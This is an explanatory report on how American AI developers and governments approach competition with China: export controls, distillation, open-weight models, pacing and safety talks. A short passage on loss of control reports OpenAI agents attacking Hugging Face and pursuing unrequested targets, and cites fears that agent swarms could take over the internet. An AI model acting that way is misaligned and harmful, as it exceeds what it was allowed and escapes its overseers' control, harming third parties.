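# Frontier AI developers and competition with China: the arguments for racing and for engagement

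## The companies, the two governments and the choice they face

Frontier AI developers, also called frontier labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Almost all of them are American or Chinese. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls companies in the two countries "far and away the global leaders" in such models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and since 2023 the two governments have also held occasional talks about the dangers of AI. The American companies disagree about whether to deny China chips and models, whether to slow their own work while China continues building, and whether to work with China on safety.

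### The developers

In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times counted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition but usually means a model that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Elon Musk's xAI also trains large models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the AI writer Alberto judged that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were ahead of the rest by September 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that researchers alarmed at OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Anthropic has published more about China than the other American developers have, much of it under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

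The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described the work of all four to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The number of Chinese contenders has grown quickly. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, but only one Chinese company could. A year later Chan said Chinese labs had "world-class foundation models", though he put their best work several months or more behind the American frontier. Chinese labs also have far less money. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about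 $80 billion in 2025.

### Chips, copies and runaway systems

Developers need compute, which means the chips and data-centre capacity for training and running AI models. Anthropic, in a paper on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, calls compute "the most important ingredient" in frontier models and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. The most advanced chips come from Nvidia, an American company, so Washington can withhold them. It does so through export controls, which are government rules that restrict selling chips, chipmaking equipment or models to certain countries or persons. In November 2026 the best chip that a Chinese buyer could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

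A lab that is short of chips can save effort through distillation, which means asking a stronger model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. The lab's model then takes on some of the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns of this kind, and Anthropic attributes some of them to DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. Chan considers the campaigns serious but doubts that they explain Chinese progress. He told the committee that distillation improves a model only so far and that Chinese labs publish work that American researchers recognise as original.

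Many of those labs also give away their models' parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Most of the leading American models are closed, which means customers pay for access but never receive the parameters. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's automated customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Chip controls can make an open-weight model harder to build, but they don't stop it from spreading once it is released.

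The remaining two terms concern danger more than trade. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is starting to happen across the industry. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Amodei's example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face and went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. This is a guess by the head of a rival company, Anthropic, though he concedes that milder incidents of the same type have happened there.

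Both sides of the China debate draw their strongest arguments from recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up its own development, developers have a reason to hurry, because a small lead may turn into a large one. They also have a reason to hold back, because people would have less time to find and fix faults in each new model.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about China often treat three questions as one: whether to stay ahead of China, whether to slow down, and whether to talk to China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, did this on Fox News in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise, so Americans should not "just hand the whole ball game to China". Sacks needs separate arguments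 for ruling out a deal, for assuming that a slowdown requires one, and for assuming that a slowdown without one gives away the lead.

A country's lead in AI is how far its best models are ahead of the other country's, usually measured in months. One way to protect a lead is racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one. Another is to slow the rival down with export controls.

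In late 2026, company leaders were discussing a form of slowing down called pacing, which means slowing the growth of one's own AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

Engagement means any talks, exchanges or joint work with Chinese officials, companies or researchers, with or without binding terms. Coordination is much more demanding, because it requires rivals to limit or adjust their AI development on the understanding that the others will do the same. A person can therefore support an emergency hotline to Beijing while opposing all limits on development.

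One can say yes to all three, as Amodei does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks democratic governments and industry to "govern the pace of AI", and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

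The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China in AI and opposes a slowdown, but it also supports some cooperation. Bessent wants American labs to keep their lead and expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his government would oppose anything "to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

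How much slowing down threatens the American lead depends partly on the size of that lead and on how much Chinese developers rely on following American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. If that is roughly right, an American slowdown would also leave Chinese labs with less to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own developers and keep a lead without an agreement with Beijing. Nobody can measure these gaps precisely, but the argument shows that two of Sacks's steps are open to dispute.

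Keeping the lead and reaching a deal are harder to combine. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. The reaction to Amodei's September essay fits that view. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", the Associated Press reported. Amodei's three answers are consistent with one another, but a firmer American position on chips gives China less reason to sign an agreement that preserves the present order.

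### From the chip controls to Shenzhen

Neither government has settled on a single position. Before their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same, while Xi spoke of keeping it "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). American documents from that autumn use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, to mean AI, not a more advanced kind of system.

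| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Chan |
| November 2023 | The two countries hold their first high-level talks on AI's dangers, in Woodside, California | Los Angeles Times |
| November 2024 | Both sides agree in Peru to keep AI out of nuclear command and control | Los Angeles Times |
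| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model on Trump's first day in office | Transformer |
| April 2026 | A White House memo accuses Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation | Los Angeles Times |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; Chinese officials announce plans for an AI dialogue | Associated Press |
| September 2026 | The Washington summit sets up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | AFP |
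| November 2026 | Washington tightens chip rules; Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI in Shenzhen | AsiaOne |

Amodei and Sacks used the release of DeepSeek's R1 to argue for opposite policies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models in at least some respects, and at lower cost, and he took this as a stronger reason to restrict chip exports. Sacks, quoted in Transformer, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hobbled American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

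The two governments have agreed on little so far. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. The Shenzhen understanding is known largely from Bessent's description. He said that both leaders want a human involved in any major military action, whereas the Chinese state agency Xinhua, in the version carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. In the same week the Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

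### Why the companies' views count, and what they stand to gain

Officials depend on developers for facts because a company knows what its newest model can do before outsiders do. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI talks with China, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals prompted the administration to explore an emergency channel. That was more than years of diplomacy had achieved. Much of the public evidence on distillation also comes from the companies whose models the Chinese labs are said to copy.

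Companies also lobby the government directly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. Nvidia lobbied the administration and Congress for looser chip controls, and in December 2025 lawmakers omitted a limit on its sales to China from a defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had influence with Trump on chip controls.

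People also move between AI companies and the US government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior AI appointees, used to be a managing director at Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024.

All of these policies have financial effects, and they usually benefit somebody who is recommending them. According to figures Chan cites, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had taken nearly 41 per cent by 2025, so Nvidia has an obvious reason to want the controls loosened. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, so they have few Chinese sales to lose, and tighter controls on chips and distillation hold back competitors whose free models appeal to the same customers. Even pacing can benefit a company that is already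 ahead. Amodei wrote in an essay that a coordinated version would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the essay, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* pointed out, and some readers dismissed the essay as marketing.

In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Chinese statements also call for caution, because a government that describes its labs as hopelessly behind may be bargaining for concessions even if it is telling the truth. The Los Angeles Times describes this pattern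 in earlier negotiations.

A financial interest does not make a claim false, but a claim deserves more trust when someone with the opposite interest accepts it. Such comparisons are often possible because the companies want different things. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for stronger chip controls while Microsoft and Nvidia opposed them, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it does what it says. The critics also have backers. Transformer, which published an article accusing the industry of exaggerating the race, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic that also paid for think-tank work behind the Biden administration's China policy.

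## What each developer says and does about China

American developers disagree less about whether the United States should lead in AI than about how to protect its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot on the subject, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published little. Anthropic's position has changed the least, so it is the easiest to compare the others with.

### Anthropic

Amodei's January 2025 post on DeepSeek set out a chip policy that Anthropic has kept since. He estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips, and argued that China's access to them would depend on how well the US government enforced its export controls. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips, and he thought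 smugglers could hide purchases of that size but not purchases of a million chips. He also wanted a ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China.

He called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" and said he did not regard them as adversaries, but he objected that they are beholden to an authoritarian state. In a footnote, he added that China should still benefit from powerful AI in science and medicine, and that the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance.

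Anthropic made the same case to the US government. Its March 2025 submission to the White House suggested agreements between governments to cover the biggest chip buyers, Semafor reported. In December, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra (2025), in *Statement for the Record*, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that Washington could control. He praised the Trump administration for refusing to allow sales of Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, to China, and urged it to withhold the H200 as well. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider keeping all American companies' frontier models from firms headquartered in China.

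The administration allowed the H200 sales anyway, along with sales of AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026). "I think this is crazy," Amodei said in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." He then joked about bragging that Boeing had made the casings, apparently mocking the idea that a sale is good for America because the product is American. He argued that spreading American technology abroad may have made sense for telecoms equipment, but that AI matters far more to the balance of power.

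Amodei's comparison of selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea conveys how much he thinks is at stake, but it describes the chip trade badly. A Chinese company can use an H200 for drug research or customer service, while a warhead has no peaceful use. Amodei had written a year earlier that he wanted China to enjoy the peaceful benefits of AI. The comparison depends on his forecast that enough of these chips will soon decide wars, and readers who expect slower progress have much less reason to accept the comparison.

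In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the chip policy part of a larger plan for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. The Associated Press reported that in a CBS interview in September, Amodei described a joint "speed limit" with China as a long-term goal that would be very difficult to reach. No other American developer has argued so openly for both a safety deal with China and strict limits on its access to chips.

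### OpenAI

OpenAI began with much the same message. Its policy blueprint from late 2024 presented AI "shaped by democratic values" as protection for America and its allies against "a surging China", according to OODA Loop. Early the next year, OpenAI (2025) called AI "a race America can and must win". In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls".

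OpenAI's enthusiasm for chip controls then seemed to fade. In October 2025 it asked the White House to loosen some export rules so that it could test AI for safety. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. The proposal had one line on strengthening export controls and did not name China, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). By October 2026 congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits. "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it," one aide complained. These sources were anonymous, and disappointment may have coloured their account, since lawmakers who wanted new chip restrictions had been counting on OpenAI's support. OpenAI replied that effective export controls remained part of its strategy for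 American leadership.

Three weeks later, on 12 November, Bloomberg reported the opposite, again from anonymous sources. It said OpenAI had privately told lawmakers that it backed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* describes three bills that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips end up. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a larger say over changes to the export rules. Anthropic had publicly supported all three.

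OpenAI also gave a new public reason for wanting the controls. In a policy paper on building data centres, it argued that an American advantage in chips gives American developers more room to pace their work responsibly, and gives the United States and its allies more time for safety standards and international coordination. In early 2025 OpenAI had mostly presented a lead as something to win, but by late 2026 it was presenting the lead partly as a way to give developers time for safety work, which is close to Amodei's view.

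Altman has sounded more hopeful than Amodei about a deal. He told Fortune in September 2026 that Trump and Xi should both receive the Nobel peace prize if they reached an agreement on AI. "I don't think this is hard," he said, as quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). "This is like a one-page document." Sacks's objection that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word applies to an agreement of any length, although one page would be enough to record a shared aim.

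OpenAI's formal proposal was more modest. Nine days after Altman's interview, the company asked the US government to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement (*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). The work would go through existing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. An OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about working with China and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*, 2026). Focal News, a small local outlet, reported that a Beijing-based safety group met OpenAI employees in San Francisco that October and discussed whether countries could slow advanced AI together (*Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco*, 2026).

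### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that Chinese AI was only months behind American AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Amodei said the same week that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a country that is far behind in chipmaking can still produce good models with the chips it has. Hassabis's estimate does not show whether he would sell China more chips, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have taken a public position on such sales.

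In February 2025, Microsoft argued against the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation that capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries. Microsoft accepted the need for national security provisions but said that the rule "goes beyond what's needed". Because the rule covered most of the world, this objection doesn't show that Microsoft wants to supply Chinese data centres with the best chips. Microsoft also does business with Chinese AI developers. It offers DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud customers and exhibited at a Chinese government-backed internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). This commercial engagement can continue without any agreement on safety.

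Meta has built its case around open-weight models, which it has released since 2023 under the name Llama. It has endorsed the argument that America leads by having the whole economy build on open American technology, and that restrictions would push innovation overseas. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in his 2018 warning to the Senate about facial recognition. However, Meta's own practice has become less open. In April 2026 it released its first closed model, Muse Spark, according to aicentral's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*.

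Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has absorbed xAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, which makes xAI's own position on China harder to identify. SpaceX has signed a general statement supporting open-weight models, but neither company appears to have said what it thinks about selling chips to China or negotiating with Beijing on safety.

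Employees of several companies have gone further than their employers in calling for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers petitioned the American government to help create tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic joined them as a company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki's signature carries weight inside OpenAI but does not commit the company to anything.

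### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia's interest in chip exports conflicts with Anthropic's policy. The company has generally favoured some sales to China, and the Associated Press reported two reasons. Nvidia wants Chinese developers to build on American technology, and it wants a more open relationship on AI because so many of the world's AI researchers are in China. The first reason assumes that labs will keep buying Nvidia's chips once they have built their work around them, and that labs that cannot buy them will have to buy from Chinese chipmakers. The figures Chan gave Congress lend some support to the point about Chinese chipmakers, since they show that Chinese-made chips gained a large share of the Chinese market after the controls began.

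In his testimony, Chhabra argues instead that Beijing wants to free itself from foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese ones, and that it will buy American chips only until it can make its own. If so, sales would help China through a shortage without making it a loyal customer. Nvidia and Anthropic could agree about Beijing's intentions and still disagree about whether sales delay or speed up China's independence from Nvidia.

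Nvidia criticised Anthropic in May 2025 after Anthropic raised concerns about how smugglers were getting chips into China, according to The American Bazaar. By August 2026, Nvidia had almost no direct sales to Chinese data centres left, and it was more concerned about regulation of Chinese firms renting computing power from data centres in other countries. It said that July that a proposal to regulate these rentals could have "a material impact" on its business, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

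At the end of November 2026 Nvidia, which had resisted tighter controls for years, said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its technology for tracking the location of advanced chips. It also signalled that it could support government limits on exporting those chips to American adversaries. Huang was due to face questions from three congressional committees that week, and several lawmakers wanted to write chip tracking into law. Nvidia may have changed its mind about the danger, but the timing is also consistent with an attempt to avoid stricter rules.

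### The open-weight letter of July 2026

The companies' sharpest public split over China concerned open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a lower cost. Reports followed that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter defending such models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Huang shared the letter in his first post on X.

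Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories when the letter was first published, including Meta, Palantir, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX.

The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open models let organisations avoid frontier prices and keep control of their own data. They conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release its parameters, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also defended distillation as a normal technique that lawmakers should not restrict, and called for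 "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models. This distinction probably made the letter easier for OpenAI and Google to sign, since both have complained of distillation campaigns against their models.

The word "China" does not appear in the letter. A company could sign it to protect American open models or its own access to cheap Chinese ones, or because it sells the hardware that runs both. Nearly 200 American start-ups also objected to broad restrictions and explained their motive more specifically, saying that losing inexpensive models would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed developers, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

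Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei explained why in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He said that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that a ban would not address his greatest fear, an authoritarian government with better AI than America's, because the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that a lab trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security services. His second fear is misuse by hackers or terrorists, and he doubted that a ban that applied to legitimate American businesses would stop them.

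He proposed to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to deter industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wrote that the tests would work only if they were global, so "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

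Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a real case on cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with closed commercial models, which refused for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly while a defence against it would take years. He presented this as a worry that tests should examine, and openness may well favour defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in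 biology.

Both sides opposed a blanket ban, so the practical dispute is about mandatory testing. Amodei says that developers find it very hard to put guardrails on open-weight models and cannot withdraw them after release. An open model might therefore fail a misuse test that its closed equivalent would pass. He wants the decision to depend on test results, and he mentions research that might make open models safer. Still, a strict testing law could keep the most capable open models off the market even without a blanket ban.

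### How well commercial interest explains the positions

Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety to shield its closed models from competition, according to Quartz. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected the accusation but admitted that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competitors. Axios also wrote that a company's source of revenue helps predict its view of open models. Nvidia can sell more chips whenever somebody trains or runs another model, whoever made it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and free alternatives put pressure on their prices.

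Anthropic faces real price competition from Chinese models. In September 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million output tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, from its higher-end V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for as many from Claude Opus 5.5, according to a Global Times comparison of price lists. The models are not equally good, but a customer with routine work has an obvious reason to try the cheaper one. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), an online summary of a technology talk show. If that was true, Anthropic had little to gain from shutting Chinese models out. But he said it six months before Kimi K3 appeared, and the head of a company that hopes to sell shares to the public is unlikely to say that it is losing deals.

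Commercial interest does not explain the signatures on the letter very well. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, but they signed. OpenAI does give away a weaker model, gpt-oss, as Google does with Gemma, and both risked little by signing because the letter obliged nobody to release anything. Meta's new closed model gave it less reason to care about openness, yet it was among the first 25 signatories. Anthropic's refusal to sign fits the commercial explanation, but its opposition to a ban does not, since a ban would have most directly removed its cheapest competitors.

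Commercial interest better explains the companies' positions on chips. Nvidia wants to sell more of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have few Chinese customers to lose and buy chips in enormous quantities, so fewer Chinese buyers could leave more for them. But commercial interest doesn't predict Anthropic's willingness to annoy its backers. Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in the company, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Within weeks Chhabra urged the Senate to block H200 sales, and at Davos Amodei compared Nvidia's trade with China to arming North Korea. In September 2026 Anthropic left a large technology trade group because it was trying to soften the chip bills.

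OpenAI's behaviour is more ambiguous. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease. Stan suggests that these ties may help explain why OpenAI went quiet on chip controls. A lobbyist quoted in the same article said the reason was that nobody wanted to challenge Trump at that moment. Nvidia still held its stake in November, when OpenAI reportedly came out in support of the controls, so the stake alone cannot explain both positions.

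Anthropic has also turned down sales. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese groups, wherever they operate. Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". He gave no figure, so the size of the sacrifice is hard to judge. The policy also helps Anthropic commercially, because it makes it harder for Chinese competitors to build products on Claude or train models on its answers. Still, Anthropic gave up paying customers immediately for later, uncertain benefits, and a company that cared only about near-term profit would probably not have done so.

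Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, thinks many of the industry's safety views are "very genuinely held". But he told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that OpenAI and Anthropic lack strong defences against cheaper rivals.

In the table, "none found" means that research for this report found no company statement on the question as it concerns China. It does not mean the company is neutral.

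| Company | Chip sales to China | Open-weight models | Slowing down | Safety engagement with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposes; backs three chip bills | Opposes a ban; wants mandatory tests; did not sign the letter | Supports pacing | Supports limited cooperation, such as on biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Reportedly backs tighter controls, after a quiet period | Signed the letter | Says a chip advantage gives room for pacing | Altman wants a leaders' deal; company wants US-led global standards |
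| Google DeepMind | None found | Google signed the letter | Some staff signed the petition | None found |
| Meta | None found | Signed the letter | Some staff signed the petition | None found |
| Microsoft | Opposed the worldwide Diffusion Rule; none found on China itself | Co-led the letter; offers DeepSeek's R1 | None found | None found |
| xAI | None found | SpaceX signed the letter | None found | None found |
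| Nvidia | Favours some sales; more open to limits since November 2026 | Co-led the letter | None found | Favours a more open relationship on AI |

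## The argument for keeping a lead

Developers and officials want a lead over China for different reasons, but they rely on much the same argument. It has several parts, which its supporters seldom separate, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work may arrive within a few years.
2. The country that has it first will gain large military, cyber and economic advantages.
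3. That country can turn those advantages into power quickly, before its rivals catch up.
4. An authoritarian government would use that power to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
5. A close race makes developers and governments on every side less careful.
6. Democracies should therefore secure a large lead over China, which would also give them a stronger hand in talks.

A reader can accept some of these claims without the others. Someone who thinks armies absorb new technology slowly may still want America ahead, but will see less reason to hurry. The claim about carelessness doesn't depend on China being a dictatorship, since two democracies in a close race might cut the same corners.

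### Aschenbrenner's version and how its forecasts have fared

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made nearly all of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, providing billions of automated scientists to work on weapons and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very fast.

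Aschenbrenner thought that the lead mattered for safety too. If it were only two months, the United States would rush ahead for fear of China, but a two-year lead would let it stop for perhaps six months at a dangerous moment to check that it could control its new systems. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking one. But he thought that once the United States was certain to win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits.

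Some of his forecasts can now be checked. In 2024 he rated Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American labs but predicted that China could become a serious competitor, and it has. He was less accurate about how. He thought China could probably make enough chips with an older manufacturing process, although he called the quantity an open question. He expected electricity to be the scarcer input, and China adds generating capacity faster than the United States. For China, chips have turned out to be scarcer. Feith (2026), a former White House official who favours stricter controls, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He could also cite Chinese executives who named chips as their main constraint.

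Aschenbrenner also expected China to steal the key algorithms, or even finished models, unless American labs greatly improved their security. Anthropic attributes China's progress to talent, distillation, and smuggled or rented chips, but a successful theft might never become public. It is too early to judge his prediction of AGI around 2027. His mistake about chips strengthens his conclusion, because export controls would have done little to protect an American lead if China could easily have made enough chips of its own.

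### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which proposes a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead in frontier capabilities by 2028. Anthropic describes four fronts in the competition: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who makes the best use of AI in business and government), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on), and resilience (who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy). Anthropic ranks intelligence first and says little about resilience. It also objects to the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line.

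In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, curbs distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Chinese AI companies sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. American defenders push Chinese hackers out of important networks, and more countries join the American side, which gives the United States more influence over China.

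In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China adopts AI across its government and economy faster than America does. Chinese military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and good-enough models around the world, especially in poorer countries. China therefore gains a great deal of influence without ever having the best model.

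In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra estimated that America then led China by six to nine months, and thought the lead could be about 18 months without distillation. Even the low end of Anthropic's target would add three to six months to the lead Chhabra estimated.

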